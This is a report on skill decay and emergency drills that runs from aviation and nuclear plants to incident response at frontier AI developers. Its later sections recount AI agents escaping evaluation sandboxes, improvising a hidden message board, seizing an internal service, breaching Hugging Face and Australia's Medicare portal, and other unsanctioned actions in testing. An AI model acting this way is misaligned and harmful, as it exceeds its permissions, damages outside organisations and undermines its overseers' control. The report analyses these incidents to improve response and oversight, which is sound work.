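The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder. A study by Kinney and O'Hare, which the review also describes, comes closer to isolating the effect of warning. Twenty-two pilots faced an expected or unexpected engine failure in a simulator. Nobody crashed when they expected the failure. When they didn't, 54.5% landed safely and the rest crashed or tried to land on water, which can be a sensible choice. The unexpected failure also raised pilots' heart rates by about nine beats a minute, and they scanned their instruments less.

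Real flights also provide some evidence. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators looked at how 13 other Airbus crews had coped with the fault that began the accident, unreliable airspeed readings caused by ice in the sensors. Four crews didn't recognise the problem and two mistook it for a different one. None of the 13 connected the fault with the correct procedure.

### Startle and surprise

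A loud bang or a violent jolt can startle people. Surprise comes instead from a mismatch between what people expect and what they find, so the absence of an expected event can also cause it. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used sudden, loud or threatening events to startle pilots, and rare or puzzling ones to surprise them.

Startle usually passes quickly. In the laboratory studies the review covers, people's simple reactions recovered within one to three seconds, but their ability to process information could suffer for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise may last longer, because people have to work out what is happening before they can choose what to do.

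In an experiment by Martin and others, 18 pilots heard a fire bell and then a loud bang during a simulated approach in poor visibility. They should have abandoned the landing. *Vector* (2017), a New Zealand aviation safety magazine, reports that only five responded well and seven were badly affected. Three of the seven kept descending until they could see the ground. The pilots then flew a second approach without the bell and bang. About a third did noticeably worse on the approach with the noises than on the one without. But the approach with the noises always came first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

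These delays matter most when people have only seconds to act. They are another reason to memorise the first one or two steps of an emergency procedure and keep those steps simple.

### Practice that varies the emergency

Annemarie Landman and her colleagues in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots each spent about 30 minutes practising engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft that most of them hardly knew.

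Half the pilots knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other half knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after their first attempt. For this group, the failures alternated and came at different moments and in different winds. These pilots took longer to identify some of the failures during practice.

All the pilots then took off from a different airport. The right engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, they had to avoid using too much power from the good engine at low speed, because the controls could no longer counteract the uneven thrust. They had practised handling uneven thrust but had never had to land this way.

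| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |

The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The assignment wasn't fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots into the predictable group to balance the groups. Two of the three were instructors, which should, if anything, have helped that group.

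Both groups took about the same time to name the engine failure, so the varied group's advantage probably came from understanding how the aircraft would behave. Three pilots in the predictable group lost control and then added power, which made things worse.

The groups did not differ significantly in a separate test in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots more about uneven thrust without making them better at handling surprises in general. But with ten pilots in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Since the main test came soon after practice, nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted six months.

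Reviewing the reasons behind a procedure may also help. In a 2009 study by Dattel and others, private pilots who reviewed the concepts behind landings and traffic patterns handled unusual landings better than pilots who reviewed only the procedures. Part of an annual refresher could therefore cover why each step matters.

There is less agreement about how much stress to include. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that it was unclear whether pilots need to be surprised or put under stress during training, and if so, how much.

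### Confidence and measured skill

People who have passed a familiar drill have good reason to feel confident about that drill, but they may also feel ready for emergencies it didn't cover.

People's own estimates of how much skill they have kept are unreliable. The newly qualified private pilots had some idea of how rusty they were, but the machine-gun reservists could barely predict how much retraining they needed. A trainer can't know how accurately her staff judge their own skills without testing them.

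Research on doctors supports this, although it mostly concerns current skill rather than skill after a break. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of themselves and outside measures. Seven showed a positive relationship, and 13 showed little, none, or an inverse one. In several studies the least skilled doctors were among the worst judges of their own ability.

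Real emergencies don't necessarily correct a false impression. According to *Startle Effect Management* (2018), by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), people tend to remember unexpected events as less surprising than they were, and so underestimate how much they have to learn from them. A pilot may also be embarrassed to admit that something surprised her.

Training can raise confidence faster than skill, so organisers need to measure the two separately. NLR and the airline KLM trained 40 volunteer pilots in a simple technique for recovering from startle and surprise. The pilots rated the course highly and felt confident afterwards. They also became more effective at gathering information after an unexpected event in the simulator, which is better evidence that the course worked. A classroom session combined with simulator coaching worked better than the classroom session alone. But NLR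 concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the training to become more effective over time, which their ratings and confidence would not have shown.

Gillen tested airline crews in two simulated emergencies, one at low altitude and one at high, with 20 crews flying each. Gillen told the Flight Safety Foundation that targeted training can help startled pilots, and suggested studying its effects over longer intervals, which this study also leaves open.

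### What teams forget

Researchers know much less about how teams lose skill than about how individuals do. A team can get worse even if no member forgets anything, because people leave. Suppose a response team has six members and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all six are still there is 26% after one year (0.8⁶) and about 7% after two. The newcomers may be just as skilled as the people they replaced, but they won't know who usually calls the control room or how much detail the team leader wants.

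Varied practice may help teams, as it helped Landman's pilots. In *Training Adaptive Teams*, Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) trained 26 teams to fly a simulated drone. Some teams practised a fixed procedure, some learned one another's jobs, and some had to find new ways of communicating when their usual ones were disrupted. The teams trained with disruptions did significantly better than the others on two of three missions with unfamiliar problems, and the teams that practised a fixed procedure adapted least well. However, the study tested how well teams adapt and provides little evidence about how long they keep that ability.

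The evidence that handover training helps is stronger than the evidence on how long the benefit lasts without practice. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports that medical errors fell by 23% at nine children's hospitals after they taught doctors a standard way to hand over patients. The study had no control group, and the doctors handed over patients every day, so they had little chance to forget the training. An engineer who hands over a major incident once every two years would have much more time to forget.

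There is even less evidence about decision authority. An operator may remember every step of the shutdown but not whether he is allowed to stop the pump without asking a manager. Or he may know he is allowed to but hesitate because the company will lose a day's production. A written rule can help with the first problem, but the second calls for practice with the people whose approval he would normally want, including some drills in which the manager doesn't answer the phone.

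### Exercise cycles at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants practise these team skills on a fixed schedule. Under US rules revised in 2011, each plant must exercise its on-site emergency plan every two years and hold smaller drills in between. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires plants to vary the scenario over an eight-year cycle. Each cycle must include an attack on the site, an emergency that is severe from the start or quickly becomes so, and one in which little or no radioactive material escapes.

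The NRC introduced more varied exercises because the old ones had become predictable. The simulated accidents tended to get worse in stages and end with a large release of radioactive material, so experienced staff could guess what was coming. An exercise without a release tests whether staff are responding to the instruments or to their memory of previous exercises.

The NRC also tracks how often staff classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protection for the public correctly and on time. It can increase its oversight if the success rate over two years is below 90%, or if fewer than 80% of key emergency staff take part in a drill, exercise or real event within two years.

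These are much better measures than a questionnaire, but a combined success rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a plant gets 92 of 100 scored decisions right over two years. It passes, even if all eight mistakes came in the only scenario where the emergency worsened quickly. The participation rule also allows a key staff member to go nearly two years without practice. The two-year cycle may be a sensible balance between cost and readiness, but it wasn't based on an experiment comparing different intervals.

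### Software and cybersecurity drills

Some software companies deliberately break their own systems to see how well they recover. Google has run such exercises, called Disaster Recovery Testing, since 2006. Engineers may switch off part of a live service or pretend that an earthquake has cut off an office. They also play a role-playing game called Wheel of Misfortune, which takes fewer resources. One engineer describes a past or invented failure, and another explains how she would investigate it.

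Exercises like these can improve the system, the people or both. If a team finds that a backup doesn't work and repairs it, the company is safer even if nobody has become more skilled. So if a team recovers faster in a second exercise, that isn't good evidence that its members have improved, because they may have repaired the software or faced an easier failure. The company would have to compare similar teams on similar failures to find out.

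In a tabletop exercise, which is common in cybersecurity, people talk through an invented attack. It is an easy way to discover that two managers both think they are in charge, or that the only list of emergency phone numbers is on the server the attackers have locked. But it mostly tests whether people can say what they would do. An engineer who says "I'd restore the backup" might need six hours to do it, or find that she no longer has permission.

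Organisers often ask participants after an exercise whether it was useful. A favourable answer may help persuade people to attend the next one, but it doesn't measure how well participants would respond to an attack.

Fake phishing emails provide some of the best measured evidence in cybersecurity, because the organisation can see who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of sending ten of them over eight months to more than 19,500 staff at a US healthcare organisation. Staff who received training after clicking did less than two percentage points better on later emails than staff who received none. People who had recently taken the annual security course were no less likely to click. The course may have taught people too little for forgetting to make a visible difference, so this result doesn't show that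 the skill lasts.

Recognising a suspicious email is also a much smaller task than managing the response to an attack. The study is most useful as a warning that an organisation can run drills for years without improving anyone's performance much.

### What to vary, score and repeat

At the pump plant, the supervisor could vary the first sign of trouble, the time of day and who is on duty. Some drills should include a fault that looks serious but doesn't require a shutdown, because operators who always shut down in drills may have learned only that every drill ends that way. Others could remove a piece of equipment or a person the team relies on. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that airline pilots routinely practise engine failures and fires, while many recent accidents have involved much stranger events. A plant can't rehearse every strange event, but it can give operators practice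 at working out what is wrong.

A drill's clock should start at the first sign of trouble. Suppose the operators take four minutes to recognise the fault, one to decide on a shutdown and two to carry it out. A drill that begins when the supervisor announces the fault would miss the first four of those seven minutes. The supervisor should record the time for each part separately, along with any missed steps and whether the right person made the decision. She should score the first attempt before giving any advice or letting anyone try again.

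Repeating an identical scenario would test people's memory of it, but changing everything makes scores hard to compare. One solution is to write two versions of about the same difficulty. Half the teams do version A in spring and version B in autumn, and the other half do them in the opposite order. If both halves improve, an easier second scenario can't be the reason. Within a few weeks of a drill, the supervisor should also have people repeat the part they got wrong, because otherwise the weakness would remain until the next annual drill.

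### Costs and risks of unannounced drills

An unannounced drill is the best test of whether people notice an alarm, stop what they are doing and reach the right place. It also interrupts real work. A 30-minute drill for 12 people takes six hours of staff time, and in a hospital it may take staff away from patients who need them.

A drill can also cause the emergency it was meant to rehearse. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff, describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see which services depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company couldn't use important systems. The engineers stopped the test, but their method for reversing the change failed because they had never tried it. They restored access another way in about an hour. This is a good reason to rehearse how to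 undo a live test before running it.

In January 2018, an unannounced drill in Hawaii led to a false warning of a missile attack. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran the drill during a change of shift, and the incoming supervisor misunderstood which shift it was for. The recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". An employee who said he thought the attack was real sent the warning to phones across the state. The agency had no prepared way to correct a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

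Frequent unannounced drills can also lead staff to mistake a real emergency for a drill. If a plant holds 11 drills for every real alarm, an operator who assumes an alarm is a drill will be right 92% of the time, but he may respond too slowly to the real one. Staff need a clear way to tell everyone that an emergency is real, and the organisers must never use it in a drill.

A badly handled surprise can also make someone worse at the task. NLR warns that a pilot with bad memories of practising stall recovery may react more strongly to a real stall warning and need extra training to overcome this. Organisers should therefore avoid humiliating people who do badly, and let them try again soon afterwards.

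Most drills can be announced in advance. The pilots who did well in Landman's experiment knew that something would go wrong, but not what or when. An organisation could announce the dates of most drills but not the faults, and occasionally run an unannounced drill to check whether people respond when they aren't expecting anything.

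## Which launch and emergency tasks are rare at frontier AI developers

To plan drills, an organisation has to know which tasks its staff rarely do. There seems to be no direct study of skill decay at frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish their launch dates, and in 2026 they disclosed enough incidents to give a rough idea of how often emergencies arise.

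### How often they launch models

Going by version numbers, major launches come about once a year or less. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gaps were 29 months and 13 months. Most launches fall between the whole numbers, though:

| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | – |
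| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | 14–35 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 218 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 63–92 |
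| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 1–60 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9–39 |

Most of these dates come from the companies' lists, OpenAI's *Release* and Anthropic's *Announcements*, and from launch posts such as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). The Haiku date comes from CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. The ranges allow for launches where only the month is clear. GPT-6.2 can't have come out before 9 November, because InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) compares it with Fable 5.2.

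OpenAI therefore launched models six times in under five months, or about once every four weeks. Anthropic's gaps are shorter than those in the table, which leaves out several models. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) compares Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8, which must have come out during the apparent 218-day gap.

So major launches come once or twice a year only if "major" means a new whole version number. Some of these launches were of smaller, cheaper models that may have needed less work. The companies also don't publish how many of the same people work on each launch.

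### What staff do at every launch

Frontier AI developers repeatedly evaluate models, write system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, tests and risks), and decide who gets access first. Anthropic published a system card and the results of a safety assessment with Sonnet 5. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 extensively before release.

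Staged access has also become routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities before offering them to other defenders.

Retiring an old model is also routine. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, less than six months after its launch, and that OpenAI generally retires models once they are two generations old. Withdrawing a model in an emergency is different because someone must decide quickly, on incomplete evidence, to remove something customers are using. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it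 withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

### The rare tasks

The table below lists the tasks that staff can't count on practising at the next launch. It includes only cases that became public, so the true numbers may be higher.

| Task | Public cases in 2026 | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respond when a model crosses a danger threshold | OpenAI, at least three times | Days or weeks |
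| Stop a training run or an evaluation | OpenAI and Anthropic, both more than once or for several weeks | From minutes to weeks |
| Contain a model that acts outside its permissions | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | None |
| Notify authorities or the organisations affected | OpenAI, including Hugging Face in July and Australia in September | None, and sometimes a legal deadline |
| Withdraw a public model in an emergency | None in the incidents described below | Little or none |
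| Respond to the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | None in the incidents described below | None |

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased model could attack software, inside sandboxes (isolated computers) that were supposed to keep it off the internet. Agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks with software tools, got out of the sandboxes and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A technical report that OpenAI published in August dates the response:

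| Date | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
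| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | After another alert, responders began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | They connected the activity with the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it |
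| 29 July | Staff found one more version from the same family and shut it down |

The decision to stop the run came 22 days after the decision to let it continue. Stopping the evaluation itself was quick, but stopping the whole family of models took several more days. Recognising that a run has to stop and finding every copy of a model are separate skills, so a drill would need to test both.

Information also got lost between teams. The on-call staff knew about the improvised message board on 27 June, but eight days later the people leading the response didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That seems fair, and OpenAI concedes much of it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it writes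 that weaknesses in its response and escalation contributed to the incident.

None of this is evidence of skill decay. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour was new and didn't fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The responders may never have learned when to stop a run, rather than having learned it and forgotten. To tell which, we would need to know what training they had, when they had it, and how well they performed at the end of it.

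### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is rewriting its incident plan to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It now aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so a pause could come about an hour after detection.

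Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic and reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool. According to OpenAI's August documents, however, people decide whether to pause, and software that would stop an evaluation if nobody answers is still in development. This difference affects what staff need to train for. With an automatic stop, they mostly need to investigate and decide whether to restart. Under the August system, someone woken at night has to be willing to halt an expensive experiment without being sure that anything is wrong.

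### Later pauses and crossed thresholds

Right after the breach, OpenAI suspended the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer and restarted it on 28 August.

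Part of the reason was a separate finding about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. On 7 August, the company announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It slowed development until the safeguards were ready, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the finding and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

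OpenAI crossed at least two other thresholds in 2026. In February it released the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. InfoCity reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Three crossings in ten months are not rare, but each involved a different danger or a higher level of the same one. Staff who had worked out how to limit a model's help with hacking would still have had much to learn about a model that speeds up AI research.

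Anthropic also wrote, in a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Earlier that month, the company believed it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since stopping some tests and training environments is a much narrower step than pausing a model.

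These pauses lasted for weeks, so staff had time to read the policy, consult colleagues and correct mistakes. The on-call decision of 27 June is closer to the unannounced emergencies in aviation and medicine.

### How often models act outside their permissions

Minor cases of models acting without permission may be fairly common. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping sandboxes in their own testing.

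These reports can't be used to calculate how often incidents happen. In September, OpenAI published six accounts of misaligned behaviour, in which a model went against its instructions, goals or safety limits, but warned that they don't show how common such behaviour is. Companies also disclose some incidents late. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported similar cases months late.

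Even if minor cases are common, a response on the scale of July's is probably rare. An engineer might deal with a false alarm every week and never have to shut down a whole family of models.

### Telling the people affected

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it discovered its own involvement in the breach. The notification was unusually easy because Hugging Face had already found the breach and was in contact with OpenAI. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

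The Australian case went much worse. In June, an internal OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some files that weren't public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

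- The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.
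- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and at least another 29 days to report it. The news then took nine more days to reach the top of the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

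Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

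His remark suggests that staff waited because they wanted a fuller picture, which is a matter of judgement or policy. There is no evidence that anyone had forgotten how to notify a foreign government. Some preparation would still have helped, such as keeping a current list of government security contacts, which could have kept the email out of a public inbox.

OpenAI has since set targets for how quickly it publishes incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the process, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. A second Medicare breach would probably be a complex case, so these targets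 wouldn't prevent another long delay, though Kwon's promise of immediate notification might.

### Legal deadlines

California, New York and the European Union each require large AI developers to report serious incidents:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
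| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act | A first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach (including stolen weights), 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |

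If rules like these had applied to the Medicare breach and the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 15 August under a 72-hour limit, 17 August under a five-day limit, and 27 August under a 15-day limit. Its email of 10 September would have missed all three deadlines. California's law probably didn't cover the incident, because most of its definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

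These deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so the eight weeks before OpenAI found the breach wouldn't have counted. A company with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still report months after the event. 72 hours is also very little time for staff to work out whether an incident qualifies, which governments to tell, and what they can say before the investigation is finished. If they have never filed such a report, they will also have to learn the form in that time.

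### What developers publish about drills

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to rehearsing emergencies. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said that its internal safety group would call for safety drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies, and recommended holding them at least once a year. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised exercises to make sure it was ready to pause training when a model reaches a capability threshold, to respond to a security incident involving model weights, and to deal with a severe weakness in a released model, possibly by restricting access to it.

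Anthropic's list matched several of the rare tasks well but included no frequency. In these documents, neither company promised to publish who took part, how long they took or what they got wrong, and no such results seem to be public. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these passages aren't a reliable guide to what they do now. US nuclear plants face much firmer rules on frequency and participation.

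OpenAI's August report describes plenty of testing, mostly of the company's systems. OpenAI is adding automated probes to check that its security controls work, and is using its own models to look for weaknesses. The report's plan for improving incident response covers escalation rules, responsibilities and decision rights, but doesn't mention staff exercises. Automated probes can show that an alert reaches the right phone, but not how staff will respond to it. On 27 June the alert reached the on-call staff, who decided to let the run continue.

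## What practice schedule the evidence supports for AI developers

A developer that releases a new model every few weeks could argue that the work keeps its safety staff in practice, and that a slower schedule would let their skills decay and make its models less safe.

### Do frequent releases keep safety skills fresh?

There is good evidence from many jobs that people lose skills they don't use, although none of it comes from AI developers.

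It then assumes that the same people work on every release. If three teams take turns on monthly model releases, each team practices only once a quarter.

The argument also assumes that releasing a model exercises the skills that keep it safe. This is plausible for the steps that every release repeats, since people who do them every month should remember how. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and report the results to an internal advisory group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, the group judges whether they are good enough, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

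Even so, the groups that approve releases may be practising less than it seems. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because staff can reuse earlier ones. A group that approves ten similar models in a row gets little practice at refusing one.

A normal release gives staff no practice in stopping a dangerous training run or withdrawing a model that customers are using. Staff could release a model every week without practising these emergency steps, just as the Boeing 747 pilots flew regularly without practising navigation by radio beacon.

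Faster releases would not necessarily make models safer, because they can take time from other safety work. Anthropic had planned to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 it changed the interval to six months because the shorter one had made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods, according to the changelog in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

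Staff can practice the emergency steps without exposing the public to a new model. They can stop a small training run started only for the drill, or withdraw a model from a copy of the service that handles made-up requests.

### Replies in favour of real releases

One objection to drills is that they are artificial, because an engineer who stops a practice run knows that nobody will blame her for wasting expensive computing time. In a real emergency, fear of that blame may delay her. OpenAI recognized this problem in its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which proposed using drills partly to test the company's responses against the pressures of its business and culture. A drill can recreate some of that pressure if the manager of an expensive run takes part and argues for letting the run continue. The company could also stop a real run just after saving a copy of the model, so it loses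 little work.

Drills also cost money, but not much. The schedule proposed below would take about 200 hours of staff time a year at a hypothetical company with 24 people on call. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), so the cost of a few drills is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

A stronger argument for releasing models often is that real releases reveal problems nobody would have thought to rehearse. A rollback drill wouldn't have uncovered the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example. But this is more a reason to release each model to a few users first and watch closely than a reason to release models often. Surprises also turn up before release, as when OpenAI's agents improvised their message board during internal work.

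Staff can rehearse a surprise once it has happened. For problems that haven't happened yet, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests using a safety engineering method to work out how a system's controls could fail. AI companies could share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in exercises.

### What others propose

Two recent proposals recommend exercises, but neither specifies how often to hold them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that existing incident response plans don't fit the risks of frontier AI. It calls for tabletop and operational exercises on scenarios such as model theft and a compromised training system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, and would measure how long staff take to assess the problem, how long the compromise lasts and how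 good the disclosure is.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, come closest to addressing skill decay. They want AI companies, computing providers and government agencies to rehearse past incidents and near misses so that staff remember the procedures and the lessons. They say only that these exercises should be "regular".

Governments have begun to practise too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis. These sessions may improve government decisions, but they give no practice to the engineers who would have to stop the model.

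OpenAI's 2023 recommendation of at least one drill a year is the only interval given in any of these proposals or in the developers' policies. The internal governance section of the 2025 version of that policy doesn't mention drills. Neither does OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, although it describes an incident response plan and the teams that carry it out.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still didn't specify how often the company would run the exercises it had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks for its incident procedures, partly because the policy described what the company would develop rather than what it already had. The list of governance measures in the July 2026 version doesn't include exercises.

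OpenAI promises to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and Anthropic promises an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Oddly, neither document specifies how often staff will rehearse an emergency, though both companies may hold drills that they don't write about.

A year between practice sessions is probably too long for the most urgent tasks. In the studies of other jobs, people had on average lost most of their gain in accuracy by then.

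### An illustrative schedule

The next table describes four tasks at a hypothetical developer. The step counts and the one-hour limit for a rollback are assumptions. The 30-minute limit is OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts, and the 24-hour limit is the shortest of the legal reporting deadlines.

| Task | Warning | Steps | Time limit | Available aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to launch a model | Weeks | 7 | The planned launch date | Written policy, report templates, past reports |
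| Roll back a public model | Little or none | 6 | 1 hour | Written procedure, an earlier model that is ready to run |
| Stop training in an emergency | None | 6 | 30 minutes after the alert reaches staff | On-call instructions, a command that stops the run |
| Report an incident to a regulator | None for the incident, but at least a day for the report | 6 | 24 hours | Blank forms, contact list, lawyers |

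The table below gives a way to prepare for each task. "Analogy" means the support comes from other jobs, and "judgement" means no study supports the particular choice. None of these choices has direct evidence, which would have to come from AI developers' own staff.

| Task | Preparation | Interval | Pass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch decision | Checklist and warm-up (analogy) | Before any launch that might cross a danger threshold (analogy), and at least every 6 months (judgement) | The group finds every planted flaw that should block the launch (judgement) |
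| Rollback | Checklist and drill (analogy) | In the week before each major launch (analogy), and at least every 3 months (judgement) | The earlier model handles all test requests within 1 hour, with no missed steps (judgement) |
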